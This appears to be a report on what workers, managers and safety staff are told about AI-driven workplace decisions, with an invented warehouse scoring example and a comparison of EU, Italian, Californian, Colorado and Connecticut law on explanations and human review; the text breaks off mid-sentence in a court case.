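# Explaining AI decisions at work: what workers, managers and safety staff need to be told, and whether it reduces risk

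## What it means to explain an AI decision at work

Employers use software to shortlist applicants, draw up rosters, assign tasks, score performance, recommend discipline and watch for hazards. Some of this software uses artificial intelligence (AI). A *workplace AI decision* is a decision about a worker, an applicant or a work process that an AI system makes, or that a person makes on the system's recommendation. An *explanation* is information for a person about why the system produced its output, or how the output was used in the decision. For example, when a supervisor looks at a performance score and then signs a warning letter, the score is the output and the letter is the decision. A complete explanation of the score can leave out everything the supervisor did or failed to do.

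Much of the research is on *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. The software need not be AI. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, defines the term to include programmed procedures with or without AI. Figures on algorithmic management therefore combine fixed rules ("three late arrivals, one warning") with models that learn from data.

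### Where software decides, and how often

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, by the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), describes systems that allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures. The newest official figures on how many people work under such systems come from a 2024 survey, reported in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. In that survey, 19% of employees said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks and 10% said one determines their working hours. Algorithmic management is most common in finance, information and communications, and transport.

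The Joint Research Centre ran its own survey in 2024 and 2025, which reached more than 70,000 workers, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Its figure for automatic task allocation, 21%, is close to Eurofound's. Its figure for automatic work schedules, 24%, is more than double Eurofound's figure for working hours, presumably because the two questionnaires covered different things under that heading.

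Surveys of firms can give far larger numbers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It counts a firm as an adopter if it has any one of fifteen tools, from shift allocation to fatigue tracking. By that definition, 90% of firms in the United States are adopters, compared with 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But a firm that tracks its drivers' location counts as an adopter even if it uses none of these tools on its other employees.

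In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) think a clear benchmark for how many workers are subject to algorithmic management is out of reach. They compared four surveys from 2024 and found that they rank countries differently. In one, 70.1% of Danish workers are subject to algorithmic management, the highest share in the EU; in another, the Danish figure is 47%, below the EU average. Their headline figure, 42.3% of EU workers, comes from the same survey as Eurofound's three figures for individual functions. Those three add up to 47%, so 42.3% could be the share subject to at least one of these functions only if hardly anybody were subject to two. More likely, the study counted other uses as well. It seems safe to say that each of the most common functions reaches about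 one EU worker in five, but the share subject to any function at all is uncertain.

In the six countries the OECD surveyed, 14% of firms have software to sanction poor performance and 23% have software to reward good performance. But Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from OECD survey data that 67% of US firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% of European firms. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% had AI somewhere in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting, mostly for routine work such as extracting data from CVs and scheduling interviews, though some also used it to match candidates to jobs. De Micheli and colleagues report that 15% of firms in the four European countries have software that monitors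 workers' health and safety, and 5% have software that monitors fatigue or alertness.

De Micheli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of AI management by how much the software decides alone. In AI-assisted management, a dashboard displays performance figures and the manager draws the conclusions. In AI-augmented management, the system proposes something, such as a roster, and the manager approves it. In AI-automated management, the system issues the instruction or evaluation with little or no human involvement. They judge that many systems now in use are of the assisted and augmented kinds. A Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized EU companies, published in October 2026, also suggests that full automation is rare, although press accounts differ on the details. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that 2% of decisions are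 fully automated, whereas Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that 2% of companies use fully automated systems and 90% say that people take the decisions. In either case, a person usually decides what to do with the output before it affects a worker, at least formally. However, these are employers' descriptions of their own practice, and a manager who approves every proposed roster without reading it would still count as a person who decides.

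### Who receives an explanation, and what for

A worker or applicant can use an explanation to challenge a decision in order to have it corrected (*contestation*), or to adapt by changing whatever the system penalises. Some call-centre agents can do neither. In Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, researchers who surveyed and interviewed UK call-centre staff describe agents whose performance scores dropped without explanation after their employers brought in software that analyses the sentiment of calls. The agents cannot see the scoring criteria, so they do not know why they lost points or how to get them back. Union representatives say these scores can affect up to 40% of variable pay. More basically, a worker has to know that a system exists before asking about it. De Micheli and colleagues note that many managers believe their staff are aware of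 the software, while surveys of workers suggest otherwise.

In *Regulating AI at Work*, the labour-law scholar Adams-Prassl proposes giving workers a notice that covers the system's purpose, its inputs and criteria, the logic and weightings that turn inputs into outputs, the outputs themselves, and their consequences for the individual. The notice would also cover how far humans are involved, what competence and authority they have, and how to have a decision reviewed or challenged. He wants all this to be concise and to avoid overloading people. It is reasonable to ask for both detail and brevity, but one document may not be able to provide both.

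Managers use explanations for a different purpose. A manager, recruiter or inspector who can accept or refuse a system's recommendation is a *reviewer*. Departing from the recommendation is an *override*, and accepting a wrong one is *overreliance*. An explanation is useful to reviewers if it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones, which is hard to do if they cannot follow the system at all. In the OECD's survey, 27% of managers who use such tools said they could not follow the logic of the outputs, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, an analysis of the EU's AI Act, expect most employers to struggle to understand their own systems fully. If so, the explanations they pass on to workers may be inaccurate or incomplete.

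Safety staff look for hazards and their causes, and an AI system may either detect hazards or contribute to them. When a system such as a fatigue monitor raises an alarm, the safety officer needs to know which signal triggered it, and also which conditions the sensors would miss. AI may also add to the strain of a job. Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic performance monitoring report more job strain, and that workers who experience both monitoring and strain are more likely to report exhaustion. This is an association in survey data, and it may partly reflect employers' monitoring of jobs that were already hard. To investigate such a risk, a safety officer would want to know how the system sets pace and targets, and an explanation of one person's bad score on one day would help little. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that labour inspectorates and occupational safety bodies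 in some EU states can also request documentation about a system.

Worker representatives and auditors look for patterns across many decisions, because a single rejection letter cannot show that a recruiting tool marks down mothers. They also need to check whether the system relies on a *proxy*, an input that stands in for a protected trait, as a career gap can for motherhood. Adams-Prassl would therefore give representatives more information than individual workers. Representatives would receive all the system-level information and, where the workers concerned consent, the data on individuals, continuously and in machine-readable form.

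### A warning in a warehouse

The following case is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A warehouse system scores each worker and issues a warning when the score reaches 60. The formula is

score = 10 + 1.5 × idle minutes + 4 × late arrivals

The average worker has 20 idle minutes and 1 late arrival, and scores 10 + 30 + 4 = 44. One worker has 32 idle minutes and 3 late arrivals, so she scores 10 + 48 + 12 = 70 and receives a warning.

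She asks why, and there are two correct answers. The first compares her with the average. Her 12 extra idle minutes, at 1.5 points each, added 18 points to her score, and her 2 extra late arrivals, at 4 points each, added 8, which accounts for the whole difference between 44 and 70. The second is that she would have avoided the warning with 7 fewer idle minutes, because 25 idle minutes would have given her a score of 59.5.

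Somebody then checks her scanner and finds a fault. For 10 of the 32 "idle" minutes, she was working but the scanner recorded nothing. Her true idle time was 22 minutes and her true score was 55, so she should not have received the warning.

| | Idle minutes | Late arrivals | Effect of idle time against the average | Effect of lateness against the average | Score | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
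| Average worker | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 44 | No |
| This worker, as recorded | 32 | 3 | +18 | +8 | 70 | Yes |
| This worker, corrected | 22 | 3 | +3 | +8 | 55 | No |

With the fault removed, lateness has the larger effect and idle time hardly matters. So the first explanation missed the error and also directed her attention to the wrong part of her conduct. The second gave her a target of 25 minutes, which she had already met. Both calculations correctly show what the formula did with the recorded 32 minutes, but the numbers 18, 8 and 25 give no sign of the scanner fault. To find it, someone has to check the input data, for instance by comparing the scanner log with the worker's own account of her shift.

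Errors of this sort also occur in practice. Adams-Prassl describes firms that screen job applicants by automated searches of criminal-record databases. Their reports often contain errors, such as matching the applicant with another person's record, and the firms do little or no manual checking before sending them to employers. If an employer's system then rejected an applicant because of another person's record, an explanation that named the criminal record as the reason could accurately describe the system's decision even though the record wasn't the applicant's.

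### The kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation accounts for one output, and a *global* explanation describes how the system behaves in general. Both answers to the warehouse worker were local. The formula and the threshold of 60 together form a global explanation, and an unusually good one because they are the whole system. A union representative could use them to calculate that one late arrival counts as much as 2 minutes and 40 seconds of idle time, and ask whether that is sensible. A model that has learned from data may have hundreds of inputs and no readable formula. In that case, a global explanation is a summary, such as a ranking of the inputs by their average influence. A summary that is right on average can still be wrong about a particular worker.

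"Idle time +18, lateness +8" is a *feature attribution*, a local explanation that gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for producing attributions for complex models. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained, and takes the numbers from that simple model. SHAP averages the effect of each input over all the orders in which the inputs could enter the calculation. For a weighted sum like the warehouse formula, with inputs that vary independently, SHAP gives the same result as the arithmetic above, which multiplies each weight by the input's distance from its average. The breakdown also depends on the point of comparison. Compared with an imaginary worker who has no idle minutes and no late arrivals, the same score of 70 breaks down into +48 for idle time and +12 for lateness.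 Neither breakdown is the single true one, and an attribution is hard to interpret without its point of comparison.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. There is usually more than one such change. The warehouse worker would also have avoided the warning with 32 idle minutes and no late arrivals, for a score of 58, or with 27 idle minutes and 2 late arrivals, for 58.5. Whoever designs the explanation picks which of these she sees, and so influences what she tries to change. Even a true counterfactual can be useless if it involves something the worker cannot change.

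*Example-based* explanations present similar past cases and their outcomes. The warehouse might show the worker five colleagues with nearly the same idle time and lateness, all of whom received warnings. This is good evidence of consistent treatment, and it could help an auditor who finds two similar workers with different outcomes. But the system picks cases that resemble the worker's recorded data, so if the record is wrong, it compares her with people she does not resemble.

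A *narrative* explanation gives reasons in prose, and a language model now usually writes it. For the warehouse, it might read, "Your idle time was well above average and you arrived late three times." This is easy to understand and agrees with the formula. But the model could just as easily add that the worker seemed to be losing motivation, which would sound plausible to a supervisor though the formula doesn't include motivation.

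A *confidence score* estimates how likely a system's output is to be right. These scores often appear beside explanations, but they give no reasons for the output. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the outputs scored at 90% are correct. The warehouse formula has no confidence score because it predicts nothing. A system that predicted which workers would miss next month's target could have one, and a reviewer might use it to decide which cases to examine closely. The score is normally calculated from the data as received, so a wrong output caused by a broken scanner can still get a high score.

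The invented remark about motivation is a failure of *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. A faithful explanation can accompany a plainly unjust decision. The attribution of +18 and +8 was faithful because recorded idle time did add 18 points. An unfaithful explanation can also accompany a correct decision, for instance if a recruiter's tool rejects an unqualified applicant because of her postcode but the explanation cites her missing qualification. Tests of explanation methods mostly measure faithfulness, while workers mostly want to know whether the decision was right. To judge that, they need the facts about themselves as well as the facts about the system.

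### Explained, understood, acted on

When an employer or a vendor claims that its system is explainable, it may mean that the output was explained, that the recipient understood the explanation, or that the explanation changed an outcome. Each claim needs different evidence. Checking the first means comparing the explanation with what the system did. Checking the second means testing the recipient, for example by asking the warehouse supervisor what the score would have been with 28 idle minutes (64, and the warning would have stood). Checking the third means counting warnings withdrawn, records corrected, hazards removed or bad recommendations refused, and comparing the results with what would have happened without the explanation. The comparison is needed because explanations can also make outcomes worse, as when a neat list of reasons persuades a supervisor to uphold a warning that she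 would otherwise have queried.

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that the AI Act's right to an explanation does not guarantee corrective action, even when the explanation is meaningful. Workers have to seek correction by other means, which vary from one workplace to another. In some of the UK call centres, an agent can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others such a review is hard to obtain. The researchers found that feelings towards the software were less negative where managers could correct its mistakes and workers could challenge their scores. This finding is about attitudes and does not show how many wrong scores were corrected.

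In the warehouse, the warning would stay on the worker's file even if she and her supervisor both fully understood the attribution. A printout of the scanner log, without any explanation of the formula, might have been enough to get the warning withdrawn, provided someone with the authority to do so was willing to read it.

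## What the law requires employers to explain

A law can require an employer to give reasons, so that a worker learns why she got a warning, or to describe the data the system held about her. The warehouse worker with the faulty scanner would gain more from the data. But the fault could instead be in the formula, which might, for instance, penalise small delays so heavily that parents on the school run keep getting warnings. The data would then be correct, and only the reasons would reveal the problem.

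Legislators differ in how much they rely on each of the two duties, and the balance they choose is a fair guide to what they expect the recipient to do with an explanation.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, requires employers to disclose personal data in far more cases than it requires them to explain decisions. Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, whether or not software took part in a decision. The employer normally has a month to reply, and must correct any wrong data under Article 16. The closest the GDPR comes to requiring reasons is a duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, along with its significance and likely consequences. Employers must provide this when they obtain the data (Articles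 13 and 14) and on request (Article 15). However, the duty is only certain to apply to decisions covered by Article 22, which are those made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the employer relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The information employers must provide about the logic of these decisions therefore mainly helps people contest them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of their own decision, because only the GDPR's non-binding preamble mentions one. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely sided with individuals.

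The AI Act of 2024 mostly requires explanations for the person overseeing an AI system. It classes most AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring as high-risk, along with AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. Under Article 13, the provider (usually the vendor) must design such a system so that the employer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

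This is the clearest statement in any of these laws of how an explanation might reduce risk: a reviewer who understands the system will recognise a bad output and refuse it. The act is written as though this hypothesis about human behaviour were true.

Workers receive less information. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the worker considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The act lists fines for employers who breach Article 26 but not Article 86, so member states decide any penalty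 for refusing an explanation.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk employment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, the chapter that contains Articles 13, 14 and 26, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the delay covers only Chapter III, on a literal reading workers have had the Article 86 right since 2 August 2026, the act's general start date. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies them, is also in Chapter III, so an employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A worker could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. The worker's reading seems to fit the wording slightly better,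 but an employer who has not yet received the vendor's Article 13 instructions may be unable to explain much, so relying on Article 86 before December 2027 would be unwise.

### Platform workers, and the proposal to go further

The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers people who work through apps such as delivery and ride-hailing services. It requires much more than the AI Act:

- Article 9 makes the platform disclose, in writing and by the first working day, which decisions its systems take or support, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Worker representatives get this information too, in more detail.
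- Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to suspend or terminate an account, and an evaluation, at least every two years, of how the systems' decisions affect workers.
- Article 11 gives the worker an explanation of any decision that a system takes or supports, and written reasons for the most serious ones. She can request a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must rectify it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.
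- Article 12 requires platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to workers' safety and health, including stress.
- Article 13 requires them to inform and consult worker representatives, who can bring in an expert.

Laws rarely require employers to disclose the relative importance of the parameters. For the warehouse formula, this would mean disclosing that one late arrival counts for more than two idle minutes. Article 11 is also unusual in combining the explanation with a time limit for replying and a correction. But the directive binds governments, which have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a country misses that deadline, a courier generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a private platform, so her rights under it depend on when her parliament passes the national law.

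Employees outside platform work have no EU-wide equivalent. In a resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament notes that algorithmic management started on platforms and has since spread across the labour market. It cites survey evidence that fewer than half of people in work say their employer informed them about digital technologies. 18% say they received a detailed explanation that covered benefits, drawbacks and their rights, and another 16% say they were told without further details. Parliament argues that an employee's consent should not justify automated monitoring or decision-making, because employees are rarely free to refuse. The resolution makes recommendations to the Commission under a treaty article that lets Parliament request legislation. The Commission can decline if it gives reasons, so the resolution itself creates no duty for employers.

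### Italy: reasons from a person

Italy gives employees in general a right to an explanation. Under Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, a worker who asks must receive a clear explanation of a decision about her position, including what AI contributed and the main parameters the employer considered. A person must give the explanation, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Articles 41 and 42 apply from 23 October 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace* (2026).

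The same article forbids employers to rely solely on automated processing for final decisions to hire, dismiss or discipline someone, change the terms of employment or assess performance. A human with real and independent authority must decide, even if the employee consents to an automated decision. Any decision that breaks this rule, including a dismissal, is void. K&L Gates advises employers that formally approving an automated output may not be enough, and that the person deciding should be able to understand the information behind the output and decide differently.

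However, a decision is void only if it breaches the first paragraph of Article 41, which requires a human to decide. The right to an explanation is in the third paragraph. An employer who refuses to explain a dismissal that a manager genuinely decided has broken the law, but the dismissal is not void for that reason alone. A worker might still find the explanation useful as evidence, since a manager who cannot explain what she considered may not have considered anything.

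Job applicants have less protection because the decree expressly excludes searching for and selecting candidates from "final decisions", even when the system rejects someone before the next stage. A tool could therefore reject an applicant on its own without breaching Article 41's first paragraph, though the GDPR and discrimination law still apply.

Italy also requires employers to explain in advance the system's purposes, logic, data categories, main parameters, accuracy and control measures, and the potentially discriminatory effects of the metrics used to measure its performance. Sources disagree on the deadline, which matters for workers hired before the software was introduced. The National Law Review puts it at the start of employment, while K&L Gates says it is before the processing begins.

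### Safety duties

Article 42 of the Italian decree requires employers to include an AI system in their statutory safety risk assessment if it affects the organisation or pace of work, how people perform it, or safety-related decisions. Examples include tools that allocate tasks or set targets. K&L Gates lists fatigue, stress and excessive reliance on recommendations among the risks to assess. Employers must also inform and train workers about the specific risks and the protective measures.

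A safety officer receives different information from a worker who asks about a warning. The risk assessment covers how the whole system behaves, such as whether its targets push people to skip breaks, and it can start without an individual complaint. Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive works the same way. Neither law seems to require anyone to tell a safety officer why a fatigue monitor gave no alert on a particular night, although a good risk assessment would cover that question.

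### California: a description of the data

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, requires employers to give hardly any reasons for their decisions. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The sponsor's press release, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), presents human oversight as the act's purpose, and the text is consistent with that. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and if the human cannot, the employer may not use the output.

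The employee then gets a written notice with the decision. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires the notice to state that the employer relied primarily on a system, that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, whom she can contact for more information, and that retaliation is illegal. She may also request "a meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The act does not require the employer to state which data counted against her, or how heavily.

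The requirement that the description be meaningful favours reading "description" to include the recorded values, not just the types of data used. An employer who answers "your scanner activity and attendance record" has described a worker's data in a sense, but she could find an error only if the answer included the values.

The human reviewer may corroborate the output with personnel files, work product or witness interviews, but may also use the data that produced it. A reviewer who finds 32 idle minutes in the same log that fed the score therefore complies with the act without detecting the scanner fault.

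Legal 500's *California Enacts SB 947* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025 because of the burden of requiring notice before a system is used, and that SB 947 drops this requirement and leaves out gig workers. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and the penalty is $500 per violation. A commentary in the National Law Review adds that employees can sue only on the state's behalf, to collect penalties, and cannot recover lost wages. The rules of proof help the worker, because once the authorities show that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the act.

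California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which bind covered businesses from 1 January 2027, fill part of the gap. According to an overview of state laws in the National Law Review, they apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in hiring, work allocation, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal. Employers must give notice beforehand and offer an opt-out, which they can limit in employment cases. People can also request an explanation of the system's logic and of how the business used its output in their case, so a dismissed worker in California may be able to use privacy law to get reasons that the employment act does not entitle her to. But the list of decisions does not include written warnings, and a system that only advises a manager may not count as substantially replacing human decision-making.

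### Colorado: reasons in the rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to consequential decisions in employment, credit, housing, insurance and other fields from 1 January 2027. Anyone who uses covered technology must give notice before the decision. If the outcome is adverse, they must also send a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role within thirty days. The person affected can ask for the system's name, developer and version, and the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also have incorrect data corrected and get a "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the employer sixty days to fix the violation.

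The statute leaves the details of what the person must receive to rules that the attorney general has to adopt by 1 January 2027, and does not itself use the word "reasons" for it. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the disclosure to give the principal reasons for the outcome with specificity. A reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If a reason rests on an inference, such as an applicant's socioeconomic status inferred from her employment history and address, the employer would have to identify both the inference and the data behind it. If a reason rests on a score, the employer would have to disclose the score. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets a public hearing on the draft for 26 October 2026, so the final wording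 may differ.

The draft still requires only modest detail. In its example of a software developer denied promotion, the employer need only name her performance scores over the past six years and her technical assessment score as the principal reasons. This is a feature attribution without the numbers, so she learns which inputs mattered but not how much, or what score would have been enough. The draft includes a counterfactual only incidentally, in an example where an applicant for a housing grant learns that her income exceeded a $75,000 limit.

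The law also leaves a gap for job applicants, who might learn where their data came from but not what counted against them. In another example, a system picks 10 of 87 candidates for interview using background reports from a consumer reporting agency. The employer sends the other 77 the notice required by federal credit-reporting law. If that notice also explains their Colorado rights and how to get information about the system, the employer does not have to disclose its reasons separately. The federal notice names the agency that supplied the report, but the employer need not include its reasons for rejecting the applicant.

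Colorado's requirements for a human reviewer resemble those in the AI Act. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, understands the principal factors and does not default to the system's output. The draft adds that the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of the person who made the original decision, that management must not steer the reviewer, and that automated decision-making technology may not assist the reviewer. The reviewer's reply must give reasons specific to the evidence. Yet in an example about a store credit card, the reviewer checks only that the system functioned properly and then confirms the refusal. If employers followed this example, a reviewer could uphold a decision based on a bad rule because the system had applied the rule as designed.

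Employers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they have done so. The draft partly offsets this by treating employers who cannot accurately explain the principal reasons as non-compliant. This may pressure employers to buy systems that their vendors can explain.

### Connecticut and its two dates

Reports give both October 2026 and October 2027 for Connecticut's new rules, and both dates are correct. The governor signed the law on 27 May 2026, according to FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* (2026). Its provisions on employment discrimination take effect on 1 October 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave*. The notice duties formally start on the same day but apply only to tools deployed on or after 1 October 2027. Ogletree Deakins read "deploys" as "puts into use". If that means first use,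 an employer who installs a system in September 2027 might never owe a notice for it. That would be a strange result, and it would give employers a reason to install systems before the deadline.

Connecticut's SB 5 covers tools that are a "substantial factor" in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, but Ogletree Deakins report that it excludes decisions about scheduling, productivity monitoring and workplace health and safety. A warning based on a productivity score is discipline but also results from productivity monitoring, so it is unclear whether the law covers it. Accounts also differ on what workers are entitled to. Moore & Van Allen group the act with laws that emphasise notice, explanations of adverse decisions, correction and human review, while Legal 500 describe notice before the decision and rights resembling an opt-out. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according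 to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*. LexBlog adds that he may first allow sixty days to remedy violations that occur up to the end of 2027.

### Who may ask, and what they get

| Law | Who may ask or must be told | What they must be told | Applies from | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Arts 13–15 and 22 | Anyone whose data the employer holds | Their data; the logic and consequences of solely automated decisions | May 2018 | Correction, complaint to the data protection authority, compensation, fines |
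| AI Act, Arts 26 and 86 | Workers and applicants subject to high-risk AI | Notice of use; on request, the system's role and the decision's main elements | Art. 26: December 2027; Art. 86: arguably August 2026 | Complaint to the market surveillance authority; fines for breaches of Art. 26 |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives | Parameters and their relative importance; explanations; written reasons for serious decisions | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Review within two weeks; rectification or compensation |
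| Italy, Decree 179, Art. 41 | Employees | AI's contribution and the main parameters, from a person | 23 October 2026 | Decision void if no human really took it |
| California, SB 947 | Employees whom the employer disciplines or dismisses | That a system was the primary basis; on request, a description of their own data | 1 July 2027 | $500 per violation; no individual damages suit |
| California privacy rules | Workers and applicants, for listed decisions | Notice beforehand; on request, the logic and its use in their case | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement by the state |
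| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Employees and applicants with an adverse outcome | The decision and the system's role; reasons and scores under the draft rules | 1 January 2027 | Correction and human review; enforcement by the attorney general |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Applicants and employees | Notice that the employer uses the tool, with further details | Tools deployed from 1 October 2027 | Enforcement by the attorney general |

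The laws differ in how much the software must contribute to a decision before a duty applies. The GDPR's duty to explain the logic is certain to apply only where software decides alone. California's privacy rules apply where software fully or substantially replaces human judgment, and SB 947 applies where the decision relies primarily on software, though the act doesn't define primary reliance. In Connecticut, the software's output only has to be a substantial factor in the decision. Colorado's law applies if the output plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome, and the Platform Work Directive covers any decision that a system supports.

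The words "solely" and "primarily" may matter more than the contents of the notice. In most workplaces a person formally makes the decision, so a law that covers only "solely" automated decisions misses most cases, unless courts look behind the formality. Employers may also be able to avoid the duty to explain by adding a manager who approves everything. SB 947 has a milder version of this problem. An employer that decides it did not "primarily" rely on a score sends no notice, and the shifted burden of proof helps only after someone has complained.

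### The warehouse warning under three laws

Suppose the warehouse operates in turn in Italy, California and Colorado, and that a model has now learned the weights of 1.5 and 4 from past data. This change to the example is needed because the three laws may not all cover a formula that a manager typed in. Italy's decree uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the act's preamble excludes rules written only by people. The manager's formula would therefore probably fall outside Article 41. It is arguable whether the formula would meet California's definition, which covers scores derived from statistical modelling or data analytics. Colorado's definition covers almost any computation on personal data that yields a score.

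In Italy, a worker asks why she was given a warning. Her supervisor replies that the system recommended it, that the main parameters were idle time and lateness, and that he agreed after looking at her record. She can use her right of access to see the 32 idle minutes recorded. If he signed without looking at her record, the warning is void, though she may have to prove that in court. If he reviewed her record but the idle minutes were wrong, Article 41 does not make the warning void, and she has to rely on the GDPR's right to correct data.

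In California, after 1 July 2027, the worker receives the notice with the warning. The notice doesn't mention idle time. It tells her that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the result. That is true in this case, but it doesn't help her, because the human consulted the scanner log. She can write to the named contact and challenge the figure of 32 if the reply includes it, but if the reply lists only "scanner activity", she has no figure to challenge. The act doesn't give her a procedure for correcting the figure, but she could argue that an employer who now knows the data are inaccurate may no longer use the score.

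Colorado law may give her nothing, because an adverse outcome must deny or materially reduce an opportunity, access to it or pay, and a warning on its own may do none of these. But if the warning costs her a bonus, the draft rules would require the employer to tell her that the reason was a score of 70, based on recorded idle time and late arrivals. She could then obtain every input about her, dispute the 32 idle minutes and ask for reconsideration. The statute lets her correct only the facts behind the score, but the draft rules define reconsideration as repeating the decision process with the correct data. With 22 idle minutes, her score would be 55 and there would be no ground for the warning. The employer would have 45 days to reconsider and should suspend the outcome in the meantime where possible.

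Colorado's draft is therefore the only one of these three employment-decision laws that itself sets out each step from the notice to the corrected score. She may need to prove that the scanner was faulty, which is difficult because her employer owns it. None of the three laws would clearly entitle her to the simplest useful explanation, that 25 idle minutes would have kept her below the threshold.

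### Whether any law requires proof that explanations work

None of these laws requires an employer to show that its explanations help workers find errors or help reviewers reject bad recommendations, but they do set standards for the text. Italy requires explanations to be easy to understand, and Colorado's draft requires plain language and a minimum font size for printed letters. The draft also requires the reasons to be accurate, so an employer who gives false ones fails to comply, however readable they are.

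Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of this, such as a trial in which reviewers try to spot planted errors. The act does not prescribe such a trial, and providers of employment systems generally assess their own compliance. The Platform Work Directive requires an evaluation every two years, which rightly examines how the systems' decisions affect workers but need not measure the effect of the explanations separately.

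New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of hiring and promotion tools. California's civil-rights regulations make the quality, efficacy and results of an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to discrimination claims, according to an overview in the National Law Review. Both kinds of test concern the system's outputs, so an employer could pass either one even if nobody read its explanations.

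Colorado may at least produce the necessary data. Under the draft rules, employers would have to record whether each human reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification, and the statute requires them to keep compliance records for three years. Someone could use these records to count how often challenges succeeded, and to compare employers who give detailed reasons with those who give the minimum. But nobody is required to count the reversals, because the attorney general's annual reports, which start in January 2028, must cover only enforcement actions and cure periods.

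## Court and regulator cases: what workers obtained and what it revealed

Court and regulator files show what some people received when they asked for an explanation. The leading EU judgment is about a mobile phone contract, but it matters at work because the GDPR applies the same rule to credit scores and to dismissals decided by software alone.

### A score that did not match the decision

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, the agency claimed trade secrecy and said she already had enough information. She had a score and a statement that the agency had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good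 credit, which seems inconsistent with the refusal.

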